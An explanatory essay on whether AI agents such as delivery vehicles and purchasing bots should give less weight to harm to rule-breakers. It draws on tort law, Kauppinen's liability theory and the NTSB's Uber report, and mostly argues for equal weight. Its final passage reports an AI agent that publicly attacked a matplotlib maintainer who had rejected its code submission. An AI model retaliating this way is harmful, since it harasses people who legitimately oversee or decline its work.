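# Should AI agents give less weight to harm to people who break rules?

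## What the question is

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone without step-by-step instructions, such as a driverless vehicle that delivers parcels or a program that buys supplies for a company. Its actions can put other people at risk, including people who are breaking a law or a rule at the time. Suppose a delivery vehicle approaches a stretch of road where people cross illegally. Slowing down there costs its operator $2 a trip and lowers the chance of killing someone by one in a million. Should the vehicle slow down, and does it matter that the person it might kill would be crossing illegally?

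Suppose preventing a death is worth $10 million. A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is then an expected loss of $10. Slowing down costs $2, so an agent that counts the harm in full slows down. An agent that multiplies harm to illegal crossers by a weight w compares $2 with $10 × w, and drives on without slowing if w is below 0.2. Over a million trips, the agent that drives on saves its company $2 million and kills, on average, one more person than the agent that slows down.

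Ten million dollars is a round number close to the figures US regulators use. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) bases its figure on what people will give up for small reductions in risk, estimated mostly from the extra wages that riskier jobs pay. If someone would pay $1,000 to cut an annual risk of death by one in 10,000, their "value of a statistical life" is $10 million. This is a price for reducing risk, not for a life as such, and the guidance cautions against applying it to large risks. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current figure, $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. With that figure, the vehicle would drive on only at a weight below about 0.14, so the exact value changes the threshold but not the problem.

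The company in the example is the *principal*, the person or organization that an AI agent acts for. The pedestrians are *third parties*, people the agent may harm but does not act for. A *rule-breaker* is a third party who is violating a law or an accepted norm when the risk arises, whether or not they are to blame for the violation. Someone who runs across the road to escape an attacker is therefore a rule-breaker. A *discount* gives harm to a rule-breaker a weight w below 1, where harm to anyone else has a weight of 1.

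An *impartial policy* gives equal harm equal weight, whoever suffers it. The Department of Transportation follows one when it requires its analysts to use a single value for preventing a death, regardless of the person's age, income or other characteristics, the mode of travel or the nature of the risk. It does this partly because transport rules usually affect a broad cross-section of people. The requirement is a precedent for equal weight, but it doesn't single out lawbreakers, so it is hardly a considered decision about people such as jaywalkers.

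A *principal-favoring policy* gives the principal's interests more weight than the same interests of third parties. If the vehicle gives the company's dollars six times the weight, the $2 cost of slowing down counts as $12 against $10 of harm, so the vehicle doesn't slow down. At the illegal crossing, it behaves exactly like a vehicle that steeply discounts harm to rule-breakers. The two would differ at a marked crosswalk with the same foot traffic, where only the discounting vehicle would slow down.

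### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Judges have dealt with such choices for much longer than engineers have, mostly in tort law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes tort law as the branch of private law that deals with wrongs, such as careless injury or deceit, between people who need not have a contract with each other. The injured person brings the claim, and the usual remedy is damages, which is money the wrongdoer pays to that person and not to the state.

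Most such claims concern negligence, which depends on the *duty of care*, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure another person. A defendant can breach this duty even while doing his best. In the leading case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to lower the risk but raised it instead, and the fire spread to his neighbor's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. Because the standard depends on conduct rather than good intentions, people can at least apply it to a machine.

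The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, two men working from a tug in New York harbor badly adjusted the lines of a barge, the *Anna C*. The barge broke loose, a tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The owner's attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called on two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

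Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He said the answer depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under the *Hand formula*, omitting a precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L. Hand put no dollar figures into the formula and offered it tentatively, to make the idea clearer. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbor, an attendant should have been aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse for being elsewhere.

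For the delivery vehicle, B is $2 and PL is $10, so failing to slow down is negligent by this test. The formula has no term for what the victim was doing. A discount adds one, w, so the test becomes whether B is less than wPL. The discount changes the agent's conduct only when a precaution costs more than the discounted harm but less than the full harm. If w is 0.1, that range is $1 to $10 at this crossing. Outside it, the agent makes the same choice as an impartial agent, taking precautions that cost less than $1 and skipping those that cost more than $10.

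Theorists disagree about whether reasonable care comes down to this comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the legal economist Richard Posner's view that negligence law is meant to make people spend the efficient amount on safety with Ernest Weinrib's view that a court asks whether this defendant was careless toward this particular plaintiff. On Posner's view, someone who defends giving less weight to harm to rule-breakers would have to show that doing so leads people to take better precautions. On Weinrib's view, they would have to show that the victim's rule-breaking changes what the two parties owe each other.

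### Four things that "less weight" can mean

Someone who says a vehicle need not worry so much about jaywalkers may mean that harm to them counts for less, which is a discount. They may instead mean that jaywalkers are unlikely to be there, or be expressing a view about whom the vehicle should hit when it must hit someone, or about how much compensation an injured jaywalker should get. A person can hold any of these last three views and reject the discount.

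If illegal crossing on that stretch of road is ten times rarer than the example supposed, slowing down lowers the probability of a death by only one in ten million. Slowing down then avoids $1 of expected harm at a cost of $2, so even an agent that doesn't discount harm to rule-breakers would drive on. It would do the same at a lawful crosswalk that people used just as rarely. A designer who also lowers w because "hardly anyone crosses there" counts the rarity twice.

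Once the sensors detect a person in the road, it no longer matters how rare people are there. A discount on harm to that person still applies, but it has little effect on the decision to brake. Suppose that braking now lowers the chance of a death by one in a thousand. That reduction is worth $10,000 at full weight and $1,000 at a weight of 0.1, while the delay costs perhaps $2, so the vehicle brakes unless the weight w is below 0.0002. A moderate discount therefore mainly affects routine choices such as speeds and routes, where the risk on each trip is tiny and the number of trips is very large.

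Predicting a rule breaker's behavior badly can do as much damage as giving less weight to harm to that person. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk and in violation of Arizona statutes. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software normally predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its past movement, but assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

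The software did not adequately anticipate people away from crosswalks, but nothing in its design put a lower value on the pedestrian's life. Those would be different engineering faults with different remedies. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and the pedestrian's crossing among the contributing factors. Whether an agent may rely on people to obey the rules is a question about predictions like the software's.

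Choosing whom to harm is a separate question. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines three students who race each other home from a party and leap over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver cannot stop in time. She can hit the three, or swerve onto the footpath and hit a man who is walking back to work. Kauppinen argues that she must not swerve, because the students are responsible for anyone being at risk. In his view, this makes them *morally liable* to that risk, meaning that they have lost, through their own actions, the right not to suffer a certain harm. Moral liability differs from legal liability, which concerns what a court can order someone to do or pay. It also differs from deserving harm, and Kauppinen says explicitly that the students do not deserve to die.

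A person can also break a rule without being morally liable. In a companion case, misleading signs send three marathon runners off a closed route, and they jump a barrier into live traffic. They are rule-breakers as defined above, but they have no way of knowing that they are creating a danger, and Kauppinen concludes that the driver should spare the three and steer toward the one.

A weight below one third would give the same verdict about the students, because three discounted deaths would then count for less than one full death. Kauppinen's own principle works differently. It applies only once an accident is inevitable, and it then presumptively requires the driver to shift the risk onto whoever is liable. The delivery vehicle doesn't face an inevitable accident, and it is weighing harm to the pedestrian against $2, not against harm to a second pedestrian. A person could therefore agree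 with Kauppinen about the truck and still want the vehicle to give harm to the pedestrian full weight and slow down.

Finally, a court reduces compensation after the harm has happened. In *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit made the barge's owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking because the barge's attendant was absent, but it did not suggest that the men from the tug could therefore have taken less care with the barge's lines.

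### When the agent only suspects a violation

It is easy to see that a pedestrian in the middle of the road is not on a crosswalk, but software agents often have much weaker evidence that someone is breaking a rule. Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a seller on an online marketplace is a fraud. The agent can report the seller at once, which freezes the seller's account and costs the seller $1,000 in lost sales. Or it can first spend $50 of the company's money on a check that would show for certain whether the seller is honest. The check helps the seller only if the seller is honest, since the agent will report a fraudster either way, so it saves the seller an expected 70% of $1,000, or $700. An agent that gives the seller's losses full weight runs the check, because $700 is more than $50.

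If the agent instead applies a weight of 0.05 to every seller it suspects, the $700 shrinks to $35 and the agent reports at once. But the check protects only honest sellers, who have broken no rule, so even someone who favors a discount for rule-breakers has no reason to apply it here. Holding back payment until the seller proves the goods have shipped is easier to defend and needs no discount, because it guards the company against a likely loss.

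Developers' published guidance addresses both sides of such a deal. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It also lets Claude treat other AI agents with suspicion once they clearly show ill intent. That suspicion mainly affects what Claude should believe and how far it should cooperate, and does not by itself settle how much a loss to the other side should count. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization among five values for the company's models. Listing both does not settle how much of the principal's money an agent should give up to spare a stranger a given harm.

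### Three positions

One position is that an agent should give harm to rule-breakers less weight than the same harm to anyone else. Another is that it should give equal harm equal weight, whatever the person harmed was doing. A third is that it should put its principal's interests ahead of those of third parties, whether or not the third parties are obeying the rules. The table applies each position to the delivery vehicle, assuming throughout that slowing down costs $2.

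| Position | Lawful crosswalk, $10 of harm avoided | Illegal crossing, equally busy, $10 avoided | Illegal crossing, ten times rarer, $1 avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight for rule-breakers (w = 0.1) | Slows | Drives on | Drives on |
| Equal weight for everyone | Slows | Slows | Drives on |
| Priority for the principal (company's costs count six times) | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

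A designer can also combine a discount with priority for the principal, and mild versions of the two can together change what the agent does. An agent that only counts the company's costs triple still slows at the busy illegal crossing, since $6 is less than $10. An agent that only counts harm to rule-breakers at half also slows, since $2 is less than $5. An agent that does both doesn't slow, since $6 is more than $5.

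## The case for giving rule-breakers less weight

Giving rule-breakers less weight needs a justification, because a broken leg is as bad for a jaywalker as for someone on a crosswalk. The fullest justification comes from Kauppinen, whose truck driver example appeared above. He argues that when someone has to be hurt, it is fairer for the harm to fall on whoever created the danger, but he does not propose a weight. Whether his argument also supports giving rule-breakers less weight in everyday driving is a separate question.

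### From minimizing harm to shifting it

Kauppinen starts close to the impartial policy. Other things being equal, a driver who cannot avoid a crash should minimize the sum of expected harms, counting only those serious enough to compete with the others at stake. Suppose she must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars. She should set off the slide, because damage to cars, however many, is not serious enough to compete with the cyclist's injury. If she must run over either one innocent person or three, she should steer toward the one.

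This default doesn't apply when someone has lost the right not to be harmed. If three robbers are trying to kill a woman for her wallet and nothing else will save her, it is permissible to kill all three. Kauppinen bases his explanation on the ethics of self-defense, especially the work of the philosopher Jeff McMahan. On McMahan's account, a person is liable to defensive harm if she is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm to someone else, and if there was in fact sufficient reason not to do what she did, whether or not she knew it. She can be liable without being to blame. McMahan's most disputed example is a driver who maintains her car and drives carefully, but whose car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the pedestrian may kill her to save his own life, because she chose to do something she knew carried a small risk to others.

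Kauppinen bases this argument on a distinction between two kinds of luck, which he takes from the political philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *Option luck* is how a gamble turns out for the person who chose to take it. *Brute luck* is good or bad fortune that does not come from such a choice. Luck egalitarians hold, very roughly, that people should bear the results of their choices but not of circumstances they did not choose. The students who leapt over the wall lose their own gamble if the truck hits them, while the man on the footpath would be harmed by a gamble that other people took. Kauppinen grants that walking on a footpath is never perfectly safe, but he thinks the difference is clear enough to matter.

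He then says who is liable. When an accident is inevitable, a person is liable to harm if and only if it is possible to shift the risk to her and she is at least minimally responsible for creating a situation in which someone must suffer harm or a risk of harm. Minimal responsibility has three conditions:

- She was in a position to know that what she did carried a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation.
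- She could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others.
- She acted voluntarily.

Liability means only that harming the person does not wrong her. Kauppinen therefore adds a presumptive duty to shift risk from non-liable parties to liable ones when possible, ideally in a way that reflects how liable they are, and not to shift it in the other direction. The duty is presumptive because other considerations, such as a driver's special obligations to her own child, can override it. Where the duty applies, it takes precedence over minimizing harm.

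### What the cases isolate

In *Reckless*, the driver cannot save the three students, who are the greater number, and also spare Sven, the man on the footpath, who is less responsible for the danger. Kauppinen supports his verdict by asking what the people at risk could permissibly do to protect themselves. If Sven had a shield that could deflect the truck toward the students, he could permissibly use it to save his life, but the students could not permissibly deflect the truck toward him.

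*Lost Runners*, the case of the misdirected marathon runners, keeps the numbers and the driver's options the same and changes only what the three people in the road could have known. The runners don't meet the first condition, so the default of minimizing harm still applies. Students who ran into the road to escape a terrorist attack wouldn't meet the second condition, because staying put would have been too dangerous.

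In Kauppinen's case *Pushers*, two people push a third into the path of a car because of a perceived insult. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer toward the two pushers if she can, even though that endangers more people. The pushers are responsible for the danger, but their victim is the one in the road, so a vehicle that gave less weight to harm to anyone in the road away from a crosswalk would give less weight to the victim.

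Unlike the robbers, the students threaten nobody; the truck threatens Sven. Some philosophers consider this difference decisive. In her book *Defensive Killing*, Helen Frowe argues that people who pose no threat cannot be liable to defensive harm, so harming them can be justified only as the lesser evil. *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, an essay in reply, defends the view that some such people can be liable, because a person can be morally responsible for a threat she does not herself pose. Kauppinen needs something like this reply. He says that the luck-egalitarian idea was never confined to self-defense and fits the distribution of inevitable harm even better, so his case depends heavily on that idea.

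Large numbers are also a problem for Kauppinen's view. If responsibility takes precedence over minimizing harm, the driver should presumably hit thirty students rather than Sven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes that many people find it unacceptable for a defender to be allowed to kill any number of liable attackers, particularly when the attackers are not fully culpable. A discount sets a limit, since eleven students outweigh Sven if harm to each student has a weight of 0.1. Kauppinen could reply that the duty he proposes is only presumptive, but he does not say how many lives would override it.

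### When the liable person is the car's user

Kauppinen's argument also applies to a self-driving car's passenger. In *Conscientious User*, Jerry keeps his car well maintained and updated, but freak circumstances send it off the road toward Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Neither has broken a rule. Jerry still meets the three conditions, because he knew or should have known that using a car puts others at some risk, he could have stayed at home without unreasonable sacrifice, and he chose to go. He is therefore liable to a low degree, and Janey is not liable at all.

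A human driver in this position might be allowed to save herself, since many philosophers think morality lets people favor their own lives to some extent. Kauppinen leaves that open, but he thinks a programmer has no such permission, because she is a third party with no special tie to Jerry or Janey. In his view, she must by default direct more of the risk toward Jerry, and Jerry may not choose a setting that guarantees his own survival at Janey's expense. So the premises that count against the students also count against a policy of favoring the principal, at least when the principal put a dangerous machine on the road.

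Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen would like him and Janey to share the burden, but the car can endanger only one of them. He suggests the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. No fixed weight would divide the risk this way. With one life on each side, an agent that counts Jerry's life at 0.99 sends the car into the ravine every time, risking his life, and so does an agent that counts it at 0.1. A designer therefore can't use such cases to work out how large the discount should be.

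Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, had already objected to singling out people like Jerry. The user whose car crashes behaved no differently from other users and was merely unlucky. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it implausible that luck should turn an acceptable choice into a grave moral failing. They do think users are responsible for taking part in a practice that endangers others, but all users share that responsibility, so all should share the cost through a tax or mandatory insurance.

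Kauppinen replies that bad luck may cancel blame without canceling liability. On this view, someone has to bear the risk that Jerry's choice foreseeably produced, and it is fairer for Jerry to bear it than for Janey, even though nobody accuses him of wrongdoing. Kauppinen adds, following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that the user of a self-driving car is like a manager, who shares responsibility for what subordinates do without directing every action.

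The reply answers an objection about blame, but it doesn't show why one user should bear the harm when all of them took the same risk. Insurance can spread financial losses across users, but not the physical harm of a fall into a ravine. The two views may still be closer than they look. If every car follows the same rule, every user accepts the same tiny chance of being the one the car endangers, and in that sense the users have pooled the risk in advance. Kauppinen similarly distinguishes asking a person to accept almost certain death for a stranger from asking her to accept a tiny chance of it.

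Burri (2020) raises a deeper objection, about fairness, in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*. She agrees that driving is foreseeably risky in a way that flipping a light switch is not, because people may drive only if they observe certain duties of care. But she denies that a voluntary choice is enough to make a careful driver liable to be killed. In her view, it is fair to hold people to the costs of their choices only if they know what those costs are, they choose against a background of real equality of opportunity, and there is some independent reason for attaching those costs to that choice. She concludes that if liability is to hold in unjust societies as well as just ones, its basis is plausibly culpability. On that view, the students could still be liable because they were careless, but Jerry could not.

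The public may be harsher on Jerry than many ethicists are. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) compared how much responsibility people assign to the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi for the same injury to a pedestrian. None of the three controls the vehicle. Zhai, Wang and Liu concluded that users of driverless vehicles may face more social pressure when the vehicles cause harm. However, the responsibility people assign to these users may be blame, which Kauppinen's argument doesn't require.

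### When nobody has to be hurt

Kauppinen's two principles apply only to inevitable accidents, not to cases where a vehicle can still brake for a jaywalker or slow down at the illegal crossing. The jaywalker may have been careless, but he has not created a situation in which someone must suffer harm, so by Kauppinen's test he is not yet liable to harm.

A defender of the discount could answer that either the company pays $2 or the illegal crossers run a risk, and it seems fair that the crossers should bear the burden because they created the problem. This is a reasonable extension, but it would justify only charging the crossers $2, if there were some way to collect it. It would not justify driving on, which makes them bear $10 of expected harm to save the company $2.

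The size of the harm matters because people are liable only to a limited amount of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who can stop an angry acquaintance from slapping her only by killing the acquaintance with a flamethrower. The acquaintance is in the wrong, but the woman must put up with the slap. Defenders are often permitted to do more harm to a culpable attacker than the attacker threatens to do to them, so a ratio of five to one isn't ruled out in principle. But someone who cuts across a road to catch a bus is not attacking the delivery company, and it is hard to see why he should be liable to nearly as much harm as an attacker.

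Writers on self-defense do use a discount very similar to the weight w. Suppose a man can stop a culpable attacker from killing him either by pushing the attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm. The leg is the worse injury, yet most people think he may push. Seth Lazar and McMahan explain this by counting harm for less when the person who suffers it is liable to it. On their view, a defender should choose the option with the least harm after the discount. This is the best precedent for a discount in moral philosophy, but it assumes that the attacker is liable to the harm. Anyone applying it to the person crossing the road would have to show that this person is liable too.

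Other philosophers limit the discount. Firth and Jonathan Quong argue that even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm when others can avoid harming him at little burden to themselves. If would-be killers keep that right, jaywalkers surely do. The vehicle must therefore brake for a person already in the road, since braking costs a few dollars at most. The right is less decisive at the illegal crossing, where slowing down costs $2 per trip but $2 million per death prevented. Whether that is a small burden depends on whether one considers a single trip or all of them.

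Kauppinen's other argument covers everyday driving as well as emergencies, because it concerns rules for general use. It draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is permissible when it falls under a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon holds that people have a weaker objection to a dangerous policy if they can choose to stay safe. In his example, hazardous material is moved to a safe place, and someone it injures may have no complaint if she had ample warning and a genuine opportunity to avoid the danger. Kauppinen applies this *value of choice* to the students, who could have slept off the party. A designer could apply it to vehicle speeds and say that people who cross illegally could have used the crosswalk.

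This is a real reason for some discount, and it avoids a problem with the argument from liability. When the company sets its vehicles' speed, the people who will cross illegally next month haven't yet done anything that could make them liable, but they already have a choice. Having a choice only weakens their complaint, though, and even the weakened complaint may be stronger than the company's complaint about $2. The choice also has to be a good one. A crosswalk fifty yards away gives pedestrians a real alternative, but one that is half a mile away, or has a signal that never changes, gives them very little. A six-year-old may have no real choice in either case. So the discount would have to depend on how easily people could have stayed safe, which is only loosely connected to whether they were breaking the law.

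The size of the weight also matters here. An agent that gives rule-breakers a weight of 0.3 would hit the three students instead of Sven, in line with Kauppinen's view of the truck case, but it would still slow down for pedestrians who cross illegally, since $3 is more than $2.

### Can a small fault cost someone his life?

Kauppinen's three conditions are easy to meet. A man who crosses a quiet street against the signal, as most people who walk in cities have done, knows he is taking some risk, could easily wait, and acts voluntarily. If a car then appears and must hit either him or a woman on the sidewalk, he is the liable party, and the presumption is that the car should hit him.

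Kauppinen argues that liability comes in degrees. A person with a partial excuse is less liable, so the innocent party should take on some of the burden where possible. In one of his examples, a pedestrian can save her life either by blowing up the careful driver or by redirecting the car into a tree, which would cost the driver a leg and the pedestrian a finger. Kauppinen thinks she should redirect the car. In most crashes, though, the innocent party cannot take on part of the harm. McMahan accepts that when people cannot divide a harm between them, even a slight difference in responsibility can determine who bears all of it.

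Lazar thinks that merely doing something foreseeably risky and then having bizarre bad luck is not significant enough to remove a person's protection against being killed. He also doubts that the careful driver differs much from the pedestrian, since the pedestrian could also have foreseen that a car might go out of control near a road. He asks why they should not toss a coin. Burri's conditions are also hard to meet in this case. The man would have to know that by stepping out he was giving up his claim to equal protection, and the city would have to give people in his neighborhood a fair chance to cross safely.

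One can accept part of Kauppinen's view without accepting a large discount. When one of two people must be hit and nothing else distinguishes them, a small fault may be a better basis for choosing than a coin flip. But a consideration strong enough to break a tie may not be strong enough to outweigh anything else. A weight of 0.99 would break every tie against the man at the curb, but at the illegal crossing it would lower the expected harm only from $10 to $9.90, and the delivery vehicle would still slow down.

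### From the argument to software

Kauppinen concedes that machines could not yet apply his principles. Minimizing harm seemed feasible to him, because an engineer could sort injuries into perhaps five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property. The engineer could then estimate the probability of each on every path the vehicle could take, and program the vehicle to avoid the worst classes first. Shifting risk to the people liable for it is much harder, because the vehicle would have to judge in an instant whether each person had foreseeably created the danger. Humans do this fairly well from subtle cues. For example, they resent a passenger who pushes them through inattention, but not one who lost his balance.

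He sees this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to limit self-driving vehicles where they mix closely with people. Society might accept some unjust harm in exchange for fewer deaths, or it might require human drivers to take over where collisions with people are likely. A third option, which he does not discuss at length, is to apply the discount using cruder evidence, such as whether a person was breaking a traffic rule. The risk of misjudging fault is one of the main reasons for weighing everyone's safety equally.

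Engineers have nevertheless designed such a discount. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) cite Kauppinen in support of a planner that takes responsibility into account in all driving, not only in unavoidable crashes. For each path the vehicle could take, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision with each road user by the expected harm. It then scores the path partly by the average of these risks. If a road user is responsible for the danger, the planner reduces that person's contribution to the average by a fraction r, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The weight w in that part of the score is therefore 1 − r. The designers exclude r = 1 because the planner would then ignore the person's risk altogether. Other parts of the score, which penalize unequal risks and the worst possible injury, do not include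 the reduction.

The planner's test for rule-breaking is much simpler than Kauppinen's test for liability. It calculates the area that each road user could physically and lawfully reach, and it can treat someone as responsible for a collision outside that area. The lost marathon runners would fail this test along with the reckless students. Geisslinger and colleagues, citing Kauppinen, acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, but they say that software must work with the limited information it can reasonably get. They also give motor vehicles a small value of r that depends on their mass, however well their drivers behave. This is close to Kauppinen's view of Jerry, and it means the planner discounts harm to some people who have broken no rule.

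There is no evidence yet of what this discount would do on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and found that it lowered the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists, compared with a planner that protects only its own vehicle. But they left responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle. They also left the size of r for a given violation to future research. One reason they included responsibility in the planner was to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of vehicles they know will stop, but the simulation could not test whether it would.

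More recent work has not adopted the discount. The planner in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) also scores average risk, inequality of risk and the worst-off road user, but it treats all road users equally. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study of experts' views, one expert thought that automated vehicles should be able to detect when others run a red light and brake in time, which makes the violation a reason for more care because it raises the chance of a collision.

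Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, would avoid most of the dilemmas by having vehicles brake rather than swerve by default in a crash. He points out that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or gender, and cannot always count the people in front of them, let alone determine why they are there. A truck that brakes in its lane would hit the three students, as Kauppinen thinks it should, but it would also hit the three lost runners and the victim of the push, whom Kauppinen would spare.

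## The case for weighing everyone's safety equally

An impartial delivery vehicle slows down at the illegal crossing because $10 of expected harm is more than $2, without having to determine why anyone is in the road. Some people defend this policy because they think a person's life counts the same whatever that person is doing. Others support it because they doubt that software can identify who has done wrong, or that it should judge.

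### Equal value and different conduct

In *Autonomous Driving*, the legal scholar Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2017) writes that a central tenet of modern societies is the equal value of every human life, regardless of race, gender, age or usefulness. She notes that German criminal law treats killing an old person as no less serious than killing a young one. She argues that states must outlaw crash software that selects victims by such characteristics. If a car must kill one of two people and has no permissible basis for choosing, she thinks it should choose at random.

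The same principle seems to apply to jaywalkers. A man who dies while crossing illegally loses as much as he would have if he had died in a crosswalk, and so does his family.

Von Ungern-Sternberg doesn't take the principle that far. She thinks legislators may allow a car that can't avoid hitting someone to hit a careless jaywalker rather than another pedestrian, because equality law gives them more room to treat people differently for what they do than for who they are. Police may kill a hostage-taker as a last resort. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that shooting down a hijacked plane would violate the dignity of its passengers but not that of the hijackers.

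These examples show that people of equal value need not get equal treatment in every emergency, but not that a wrongdoer's life counts for less. Police may shoot the hostage-taker only if nothing else will save the hostages, even though a siege costs far more than a shot. In the illegal crossing case, the vehicle can protect everyone for $2.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed to draw up guidelines for self-driving vehicles, proposed a test that giving less weight to rule-breakers' safety would probably fail. The commission reasoned that software that minimizes the number of victims could be justifiable if it reduces every road user's risk equally. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so everyone has an interest in the rule. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people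 whom nobody can identify beforehand.

Discounting harm to people who cross illegally leaves them with more risk than everyone else. A defender might answer that nearly everyone crosses illegally at times and everyone benefits from cheap deliveries. But even if the crossers were also the company's customers and the company passed on everything it saved, on each trip they would gain $2 and take on a risk that, by the reasoning behind the $10 million figure, they would pay $10 to avoid. They would turn that deal down unless the discount also changed how people behave, for instance by persuading them to use the crosswalk.

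### A small fine and a risk of death

Until New York City legalized jaywalking in 2024, the maximum penalty was $250, according to Michigan Public (2024). A vehicle that gives less weight to jaywalkers' safety raises their risk of death, which seems out of proportion to such a minor offense.

Comparing the harm with the maximum fine understates the gap, because the police rarely ticketed anyone. They wrote 467 summonses for illegal crossing in 2023, according to Streetsblog NYC's *ON THE BIAS* (2024). If each of the city's roughly eight million residents had crossed illegally once that year, the average fine per crossing would have been less than two cents, even at $250 a summons. Suppose that one person crosses illegally for every passing vehicle in the delivery example. A vehicle that doesn't slow down then exposes that person to $10 of expected harm, several hundred times the average fine.

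Kauppinen's account of liability suggests the reply that bearing a risk isn't a punishment. A court fines someone for what he did, whereas liability is about who should suffer a harm that someone has to suffer. Countries without a death penalty still let people kill in self-defense, and an attacker who dies that way isn't being punished. Fines are also a poor measure of wrongdoing, since fines for speeding are fairly low too, even though speeding kills other people.

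This reply works only where someone has to be hurt, as in the truck case but not at the illegal crossing. The company might say that it isn't punishing anyone either, just choosing not to pay for a precaution, like a city that doesn't light a park at night. But unlike the city, which doesn't cause the darkness, the company creates the danger by putting the vehicle on the road.

The company could instead defend the discount as a way to discourage jaywalking, as Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp partly did for their planner. The risk of death is then a penalty, so it can again be compared with the $250 fine. It isn't clear that even real penalties discouraged jaywalking. Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported that the chair of the New York council's transportation committee said there was little evidence that they changed how pedestrians behave.

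### How often a suspicion is wrong

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sellers on an online marketplace are fraudsters, and a purchasing agent is right 95% of the time about fraudsters and honest sellers alike. It flags 95 of the fraudsters and 5% of the 9,900 honest sellers, or 495 people, so 84% of the sellers it flags are honest. An agent that was right 99% of the time would flag 99 fraudsters and 99 honest sellers, so half of the sellers it flagged would still be honest.

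A discount makes these errors expensive for honest sellers. In the earlier marketplace example, a reported seller loses $1,000 in sales, and a conclusive check costs $50. Checking a flagged seller prevents an expected loss of $840. An agent that gives sellers' losses full weight therefore checks all 590, at a cost of $29,500. An agent that applies a weight of 0.05 to everyone it flags values each check at only $42, so it checks no one and the honest sellers lose $495,000.

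A supporter of the discount can reply that this agent's mistake was statistical rather than moral, because it should have scaled the discount by the chance that a seller was guilty. If losses to fraudsters have a weight of 0.05 and losses to honest sellers have full weight, the average weight for a flagged seller is about 0.85. The reply is correct, but the remaining discount is so small that the agent would nearly always do what an impartial agent does.

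Violations are easier to see on the road. Where jaywalking is illegal, almost everyone crossing in the middle of a block is breaking the rule, but a vehicle can't easily tell whether they are to blame. Some are children, and others are confused or running from danger. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that responsibility for an accident often becomes clear only afterward, and that a car can't always direct the harm at the responsible person alone. If a bus driver falls asleep and drifts into oncoming traffic, a car that hits the bus also endangers its passengers. Hölzer notes that small bodies are harder for sensors to detect, so children, who have the best claim to an exemption, are among the people a vehicle is most likely to miss.

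Even a small share of blameless people can change the decision. Suppose a designer gives them full weight and everyone else at the crossing a weight of 0.1. The vehicle should then slow down if more than one in nine of the people who cross there are blameless, which is quite likely near a school or a nursing home.

### A maintainer who broke no rule

These calculations treat an agent's errors as random, but an agent may be especially likely to find fault with people who get in the way of its task.

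In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because he had meant the task for human contributors. The agent looked up his past work and published a blog post attacking him. A follow-up post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described the first as a counterattack, accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a smaller speedup from him, and drew the lesson "Don't accept discrimination quietly."

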